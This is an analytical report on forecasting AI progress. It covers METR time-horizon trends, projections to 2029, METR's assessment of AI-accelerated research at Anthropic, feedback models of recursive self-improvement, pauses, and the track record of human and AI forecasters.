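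Naam disputes that the ratio is fixed, arguing that the gap between METR-style estimates and the tasks models complete inside AI companies is already 33-fold at OpenAI and is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does report far lower success on its own research tasks than METR's trend would suggest. If Naam is right, the length of real work tasks that models can complete doubles more slowly than the length of METR's tasks, and a forecast for real work needs a slower doubling rate as well as a corrected starting point.

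A 50% success rate is also too low for many uses. METR replies that the 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects the same at higher reliability. It doesn't report a 99% time horizon because this would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. On the logistic curve above, a model that succeeds on half of 40-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Nobody has tested the curve that far out, so the true figure could be quite different, but such a model could still fail too often on much shorter tasks for someone who needs near-certain success.

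METR's results come mostly from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. So a forecast for software doesn't show when AI will reach the same time horizon in law or accounting, even if the doubling times turn out to be similar.

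### What the doubling times imply for 2029

The table projects a 40-hour time horizon in September 2026 three years forward, using four of METR's doubling times. A working year is 12 months of 167 hours.

| Basis | Doubling time | Growth in three years | Time horizon in September 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 39× | 9 months of work |
| Models since 2023, January 2026 tasks | 131 days | 330× | 7 years |
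| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 1,000× | 20 years |
| Models since 2024, January 2026 tasks | 89 days | 5,000× | 100 years |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 130, while the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which made that measurement look nearly useless, spans a factor of 12. The doubling time therefore matters more to a three-year forecast than the latest model's exact score. Uncertainty within a single row is also large. METR's interval for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which implies between 110-fold and 1,200-fold growth over three years.

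All four rows also assume that the doubling time stays constant. METR compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, on which each doubling takes less time than the last, and found the exponential fitted much better. That comparison ended in March 2025, so it includes few of the models from the fast period. It is good evidence against a straight line, but weaker evidence that the doubling time will stay constant until 2029.

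The larger figures are hard to interpret. A time horizon of 20 years would mean a model can do half the projects that would take one skilled person 20 years. People rarely do such projects alone, and projects that a team could easily split up wouldn't count as single long tasks under METR's rules.

METR measures time horizons by timing people on tasks, which will become impractical as the tasks get longer. At the current rate, the best models would reach a time horizon of one working year around May 2028. To measure this the same way, METR would have to pay people to work on single tasks for a year or more, and by the time they finished, the time horizon of the newest models would have doubled several times.

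## What can change the pace within three years

All the projections for 2029 so far assume a steady pace of progress. The pace rose in 2024, probably rose again in late 2025, and could change more than once before 2029. How much warning forecasters get depends on the cause. They can foresee an electricity shortage years ahead, but a company may keep a new training method secret until it releases a model trained with it.

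### Reasoning models

Most earlier language models began their answer almost immediately. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, writes out a long chain of working, including false starts and corrections, before answering. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning. Developers could now also use compute to train longer on practice problems or to let the model reason longer about each question. Better pre-training doesn't explain o1's lead over GPT-4o, since the two have the same pre-training loss.

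Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to early data, checked the curve's predictions against the next six months of data, then added one more observation and repeated this.

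On the first three measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted the scores best. On this test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of verifiable tasks in maths and programming, so the faster rate may not apply to other work.

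A trend line fitted in August 2024 couldn't have included this change, because no company had yet released a reasoning model. Epoch AI published its test 19 months after o1's release, more than halfway through a three-year forecast. Even then, several accelerating curves did about as well as the two lines, so forecasters knew that progress had sped up but not which rate to extend.

The timing of such a change matters as well as its size. If the pace doubles six months into a three-year forecast, developers make 5.5 years' worth of progress at the old rate, compared with 3.5 if it doubles six months before the end. Forecasters can allow for new methods in general, but with only one clear example since 2023, they can hardly estimate how often new methods will appear.

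### Early signs that AI was speeding up research

There was more warning that AI might speed up AI research, though people disagreed about what the signs meant. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had still probably more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

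Others expected a smaller speed-up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to thezvi. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests were saturating.

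### METR's study inside Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, and staff surveys, and they held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

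METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2× (1.3× or 3× would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI, since October 2025 | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1× to 2.9× |
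| Models from other developers included | 1.4× |

The last two rows come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Scores that were too low would make the speed-up look too large. For instance, if Anthropic's true earlier rate was 20% higher than METR's figure, the 1.9 would fall to 1.6.

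The result also depends on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found a larger speed-up than the 1.7 times Anthropic had given in the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three internal models that finished training between July and October. Forecasters with only public scores couldn't have seen these results, and thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend.

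METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% is much harder to assess than the 1.9 because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing so much to AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

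The public evidence for the 80% is weak. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because the staff had put little effort into them, and because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company.

### The AI Futures Project revises its dates

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier. They took the estimates to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate (80% of a 0.9 increase is about 0.7), which would put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026, even with the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, the author who expected the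 fastest progress.

Their main forecast is when AI will reach the level of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo previously gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. All the authors now expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

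They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent pace in a straight line, and mid-2028 by extending staff reports of their own productivity. They also kept only the simulated histories from their existing model in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later, because progress then accelerated more slowly than in most of those histories.

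The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, since most of them start from Anthropic's data or METR's estimate. The filtering also treats that estimate as correct. Suppose the original 4% was reasonable, and METR would report such a result 60% of the time if the speed-up was real and 15% of the time if it wasn't. The chance that the speed-up was real would then be only 14%:

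0.04 × 0.60 / (0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.15) = 0.14.

The 60% and 15% are invented, but anyone who adopts the new dates has to either trust METR's result a great deal or conclude that the 4% was far too low. Lifland and colleagues examined several possible faults in their model but could not say firmly which one had misled them.

### Money and experiments as an alternative explanation

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that spending on AI research is what accelerated, according to Noahpinion's *Roundup #91*. Their data show a smooth decline in how much capability each research dollar buys. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that they also fitted an economic model of self-improving AI and concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

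The blog questions the use of ECI points to measure capability. If each extra ECI point multiplies what a model can do, as some people argue, a dollar that buys fewer points could still buy as much capability as before. But METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute the argument, because companies also spend heavily on compute for experiments.

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, so effective compute grows 50-fold. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means growth of 50 × 50, or 2,500-fold, a year. If training compute still grows fivefold, efficiency must grow 500-fold, which is 2.7 times its old pace on the same scale. Cotra (2026) similarly estimates 2.5 to 3 times in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

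Finding these efficiency gains takes both researchers' working time and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally and that only working time grows faster than before. She estimates that researchers' work must then speed up 4 to 9 times, roughly the square of the speed-up in efficiency gains. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she suggests the required speed-up today may be about 10 times.

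The required speed-up is much smaller if experiment compute also grew faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI systems. If experiment compute stayed on its old trend, a 2.7-fold speed-up in software progress would take about 6 times as much labour. If both inputs rose together, it would take 2.7 times as much of each. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to increase both, since its researchers would otherwise have had more ideas than they could test. On that assumption, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. This is probably because, with these exponents, labour would then account for 55% of the software speed-up, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

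The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether extra compute or AI's help with research caused the acceleration, because it doesn't show how fast Anthropic's experiment compute grew. A forecaster still has to choose between the two explanations, because they lead to different predictions for 2029. If extra compute was the cause, the faster pace will last only while Anthropic can keep increasing its spending quickly. If AI was the cause, better models will speed up the work on their successors.

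### Why small changes in the feedback matter so much

A simple calculation shows how sensitive a three-year forecast is to this feedback. Let x be the progress made from now on, in years of progress at the old pace, and suppose the pace today is twice the old one. As AI improves, it helps more with research, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. Let k be the net effect, so that each further year's worth of old progress raises the pace by roughly k:

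pace = 2 × e^(kx)

After t years, total progress is

x = −ln(1 − 2kt) / k

or simply 2t if k is zero.

| Net feedback k | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| 15% | 2.4 | 6.1 | 15.4 |

After one year, the rows run from 1.8 to 2.4, a narrower range than METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the past year, so a forecaster might not be able to tell which row is right even with a year of new data. After three years, the top and bottom rows differ by more than a factor of three. If k is above about 17%, the formula gives infinite progress within three years, which is impossible, so it must stop applying before then.

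The value of k depends on how much of the increase in pace AI caused, which is disputed. If the pace doubled while Anthropic made two years' worth of progress, and AI caused 80% of the increase, k is about 29% and the formula reaches infinity after 1.7 years. If AI caused 44%, k is about 18% and it takes 2.7 years. This is why Cotra can write that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

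But k may be much smaller. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* lists other interpretations of METR's result, including a one-time jump and training aimed too closely at the metrics. After a one-time jump, the faster pace could last even if k were zero.

Economists have tried to estimate the strength of this feedback by looking at each step in the loop. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, shows that it depends on the product of the steps' elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI adds 0.8% to research output, and 1% more research output improves AI by 0.9%. The first 1% then leads to a further 0.72%, then about 0.5%, and the gains keep shrinking. If the product were above one, each gain would be larger than the last. Wu roughly estimated, before METR's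 study, that the loops weren't yet strong enough to sustain the acceleration but were getting stronger.

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) simulated developers with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. The acceleration sustained itself in 49% of simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was how quickly efficiency improves.

Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the present loop is probably too weak, because running more AI agents in parallel solves many problems faster but gives quickly diminishing gains on harder ones. If so, a company can't replace one excellent researcher with a huge number of mediocre ones, and k will depend more on how good the best model is than on how many copies the company can run.

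### Decisions to slow down

People can also change the pace on purpose. If all developers stopped for three months and then continued exactly as before, every later milestone would arrive three months late, whatever the value of k. The capability lost by a fixed date, however, would depend heavily on k. With no feedback, progress after three years would fall from 6.0 to 5.5 years' worth. With k at 15%, it would fall from 15.4 to 11.6, because the pause removes the three fastest months.

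A real pause may have less effect. A company that stops training its largest models but keeps running small experiments can apply what it learned when it resumes. If only one company pauses, a rival can set the next record. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has given this as a reason for not stopping alone and has said it would slow or pause only if competitors near the frontier verifiably did the same.

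On 12 September 2026, while METR's study was under way, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. AP notes that the Trump administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

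Public support for a slowdown is therefore poor evidence that one has begun. METR still estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate in October. Commitments that outsiders can check, such as a delayed training run or a limit on compute, are better evidence.

Trend lines can't predict such decisions, but forecasters can give them probabilities. Lifland and colleagues' 2027 dates assume that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall forecast is

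0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%.

Two forecasters can therefore agree completely about the technology and still give different dates because they disagree about politics.

The effect of government action would depend on which input it limited. Tadepalli thinks his result strengthens the case for restricting research compute. Under the formula he uses, halving experiment compute while keeping labour the same would slow software progress to 73% of its previous pace (0.5^0.45). Training compute could keep growing, so overall progress would slow by less. A limit on only the size of training runs would not restrict experiments.

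### Chips and power

METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. The finding also covers only a third of a three-year forecast, and the limits on financing and chip supply described earlier would mostly take effect after those 12 months.

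A gradual shortage would slow progress less than one might expect. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold and efficiency still grew tenfold, effective compute would grow 25-fold a year instead of 50-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that would be 82% of the old pace. If training compute did not grow, the pace would be 59% of the old one. Both figures may be too high, since researchers also need compute to find efficiency gains.

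Forecasters can predict most changes in the supply of compute from construction plans and chip orders. A war or an export ban could cut chip deliveries with much less notice. Developers would still have the chips they had already installed, so at first the cut would reduce only the growth of their compute.

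## How surveys and tournaments have done

People who forecast AI two to four years ahead have mostly underestimated progress. One-year forecasts of benchmark scores have usually been more accurate.

The longest record comes from a 2016 survey in which AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning researchers when 32 tasks would become feasible for AI. In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt started a four-year prize contest on four benchmarks through the forecasting platform Hypermind. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, on what would happen in 2025.

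This table lists the results in order of lead time. For the XPT, it gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

| Lead time | Exercise | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MATH and MMLU scores in mid-2022 | In the far upper tail of the forecasts |
| 1 year | Steinhardt's own forecasts, 2022 | MATH and MMLU scores in June 2023 | At the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts |
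| 1 year | AI Digest survey for 2025 | RE-Bench (machine-learning research): 1.1 | 1.13 |
| 1 year | AI Digest | SWE-bench Verified (software): 88% | 80.9% |
| 1 year | AI Digest | Cybench (cybersecurity): 62% | 82% |
| 1 year | AI Digest | OSWorld (using a computer): 60% | 72.6% |
| 1 year | AI Digest | FrontierMath (very hard maths): 40% | 40.7% |
| 1 year | AI Digest | OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level: 60% chance | Yes |
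| 1 year | AI Digest | OpenAI raises its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats: 30% chance | Yes |
| 1 year | AI Digest | OpenAI raises its risk level for model autonomy: 65% chance | Yes |
| 1 year | AI Digest | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| 1 year | AI Digest | Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem: 2% | 0.625% |
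| Up to 3 years | XPT, 2022 | MATH: experts 21.4%, superforecasters 9.3% | Happened |
| Up to 3 years | XPT | MMLU: experts 25%, superforecasters 7.2% | Happened |
| Up to 3 years | XPT | QuALITY (reading long texts): experts 43.5%, superforecasters 20.1% | Happened |
| Up to 3 years | XPT | Olympiad gold medal: experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 |
| 4 years | Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MATH: 52% in 2025 | 50.3% by mid-2022 |
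| 5.5 years | AI Impacts survey, 2016 | About 9 of 32 tasks feasible | About 10 |

### Two to six years ahead

MATH is a set of competition math problems. In 2021 the best model solved 7% of them, and forecasters in Steinhardt's contest expected the best score to reach 52% by 2025. The forecast surprised Steinhardt, who wasn't sure his own range would have included 50%. Within a year, Google's model scored 50.3%, close to what the forecasters had expected after four years. Steinhardt writes in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

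The XPT's participants made the same kind of error. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. On the four about AI benchmarks and the olympiad, experts gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. They weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 600,000, but the actual total was about 10,000.

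The researchers in the 2016 survey did better, at least on the total number of tasks achieved. For each task, they estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the task was feasible, meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it tried. Their median answers implied that AI would have achieved about nine of the 32 tasks by February 2023, and it had publicly achieved about ten. The count of ten depends on some debatable judgments, and any count from 7 to 15 would be defensible.

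The total doesn't show that the researchers erred in both directions. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics. They had thought it would take ten years for AI to have an even chance of writing good Python code. They had also expected it to beat people at Angry Birds within about four years, but it hadn't, probably because no leading lab had seriously tried.

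Rounding each forecast down to the nearest of the three probabilities gives the researchers a Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance would have scored the same, though nobody could have known in advance to choose 31%. The researchers' score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had put every date 1.5 times further away, and to 0.29 if they had put every date 1.5 times closer, so they had no obvious bias towards fast or slow progress.

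This may have been partly luck. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, respondents seem to have predicted that several tasks were about five years away, but ChatGPT could do them within months. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. In 2016, when asked how long it would take for machines to have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, researchers said 40 years. When the survey asked for the chance of this happening within 40 years, the median answer was 30%.

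### One year ahead

The AI Digest respondents were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. OpenAI announced o3 while people were still answering, which raised some of the starting scores. Measured from the higher scores, respondents expected 94% of the gain that followed on RE-Bench and 96% on FrontierMath, but only 74% on OSWorld and 57% on Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected a gain of 16 points, and the models gained 9.

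Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but it later corrected that score to 72.6%, which raised the respondents' error from about 6 points to about 13. The RE-Bench result is also uncertain, because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and newer models that nobody had tested might have scored higher.

The forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Respondents did worst on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Many argued that models wouldn't invent novel threats, and they may have been right. But OpenAI would also raise the level if a model gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and this happened sooner than respondents expected.

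Respondents underestimated revenue, which was almost twice their forecast. They forecast AI progress fairly well but overestimated how much public attention would follow from it. They expected the share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's main problem to reach 2%, but it rose only from about 0.4% to 0.625%.

Steinhardt's contestants badly underestimated progress in their first year, so a short lead time doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022, after seeing that miss, and the results a year later fell near the middle of his range. Sarma and colleagues report that machine-learning researchers also became better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated benchmark scores. Experience may therefore have improved the one-year forecasts as much as the shorter lead time did.

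AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on 25 January 2026. Its questions cover benchmark scores, revenue, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Most of the answers need year-end data, but some individual predictions for 2026 can already be roughly compared with results. One forecaster expected the best ECI score to reach 169 and METR's longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours. The ECI record was 166 in September, and at 14 points a year it would reach about 170 by the end of December. METR's November results, on its new tasks, already suggest a time horizon of about 40 hours.

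Some predictions about mathematics have also come true. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks a forecast that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad, after every model had failed to solve the hardest one in 2025. The forecast came true in July, when several systems got perfect scores. The forecaster also predicted that AI would write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. This was harder to judge, because AI had found proofs for more than a dozen open questions but some readers doubted that it could explain them well enough.

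### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate across all 38 resolved XPT questions. The tournament's most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, where one standard deviation is a typical difference between individual participants. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But on the AI questions, experts were clearly less wrong than superforecasters.

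Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between these groups. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original paper on the AI Impacts survey, warned that political experts had once done worse than crude statistical extrapolation, but suggested that averaging many answers might help. In the XPT, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it was no more accurate than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The algorithm had an advantage because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen.

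The correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk by 2100 was close to zero, so these results don't show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and will continue until 2028. Each month it surveys more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters about AI, with 1,400 members of the public as a comparison. In the first three rounds, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave very similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but where they differed, they tended to expect less progress.

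Most of LEAP's early questions concern 2030 or 2040, so its accuracy is largely unknown. One question asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress best matched the world, and the average answer was 23%. The Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after critics objected. The two differ because an expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and still think the scenario has almost no chance.

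### Testing the explanations

Some forecasters seem to have ignored existing trends. Among the few dozen AI Digest respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts, some said the test was hard but didn't extrapolate from past scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might attract scrutiny.

The clearest evidence is on spending. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates at the time. Experts expected spending on training to grow by 5.7% to 19.5% a year and superforecasters by 6.4% to 11%, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91.4%. Some participants argued that training costs had been stable for years or that companies were cutting back. The experts estimated that a training run cost $60 million. Three years later, a run would cost about $100 million at their fastest growth rate and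 about $420 million at Epoch AI's fastest. Grok 4, released in 2025, cost about $500 million.

But forecasters also missed when they had almost no trend to follow, and when they followed one. MATH was a new benchmark in 2021, so Steinhardt's contestants had few past scores to extrapolate from. Many AI Digest respondents extrapolated from past revenue growth, which they estimated at two to three times a year, but revenue then grew 4.8-fold.

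An old starting figure explains part of that revenue error. The survey listed annualized revenue as $4.7 billion, but the figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024. By December, the three companies' annualized revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the old figure. If respondents had multiplied the newer figure by 3.4, they would have forecast about $22 billion, which would have closed 40% of the gap between the median forecast and the actual $30.4 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents also started from an outdated score, but the group's forecast was still too high.

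The evidence covers only a few questions, and they are closely related. MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad all depend largely on how well language models read and reason. If the XPT's forecasts had been unbiased, progress would have beaten the median forecast on all four one time in 16 if the results were independent, but half the time if one cause determined them all.

This also makes it hard to say how much better the experts were. If the questions were independent, the four outcomes would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If all four results depended on a single cause, a fairer ratio would be about 3. Steinhardt's contest adds little independent evidence, because it used two of the same benchmarks in the same period.

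Asking more questions helps only if they resolve and cover different things. In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasts about AI progress from Metaculus, with lead times from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

The AI Digest forecasts may also have been accurate because of who answered. The survey recruited people mainly through X and a newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. People with such views might forecast well in a year of fast progress simply because they always expect fast progress.

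Comparisons within the group only weakly support this idea. People who expected machines to overtake humans by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but were no more accurate overall. Everyone in the group had chosen to follow AI closely, however, so the comparison can't show how a random sample of experts would have done. Selection probably also made the forecasts in Steinhardt's contest less accurate. He later suspected that his Hypermind forecasters weren't especially good at AI questions or hadn't tried hard enough, although some AI specialists he consulted had been surprised too.

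The record therefore doesn't give forecasters a reliable correction. Predicting faster progress in every forecast would have improved the XPT's AI forecasts but worsened the AI Digest forecast for SWE-bench Verified.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts themselves, on AI and other subjects. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models had better Brier scores than the human crowd but were well behind a group of expert forecasters. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI could outperform its user community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

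AI systems had nearly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench by July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the answers of several models. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. These results are consistent with parity but don't prove it.

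The comparison also relies on superforecasts from 2024, which the Institute adjusts statistically to compare with AI forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this isn't a live contest. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Institute itself says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

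Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market price before answering. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, as of August, 442 of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved market questions had done worse than that price. None had clearly beaten it after correcting for the number of forecasters tested, though Cassi AI's system and the superforecaster median came closest. An AI that copied the market price would therefore have ranked near the top.

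AI systems have also competed with people in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament on current events. An AI from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, and AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the summer cup, which ended in September. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, though. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who has worked with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

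None of these results shows how well AI forecasts two or three years ahead. The Metaculus Cup lasts four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest lead times. A forecaster at Mantic, another AI forecasting company, thinks human judgement still has an advantage on forecasts several years ahead, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test. Much of the evidence for superforecasters' skill also covers short periods. A 2015 study found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

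*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six AI models could predict scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. Each model was scored on advances that came after its training data ended. No model was right more than 53% of the time about whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

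The models also predicted dates that were too late. The median error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o, and was 6.5 months for GPT-5.4, the newest model tested. The models did better on AI than on fields such as biology and chemistry. But the date questions covered only advances that had already happened. Leaving out those still to come makes forecasts look too late, as Lehmann found with questions that resolve early.

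One question avoids this problem because the researchers asked it before anyone knew the answer. In April 2026, when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the computer-use benchmark, was 79.6%, they asked models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

In a separate comparison on 100 AI-related advances, people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, while GPT-4o, given the same background material, answered 52.5% correctly. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones may do better.

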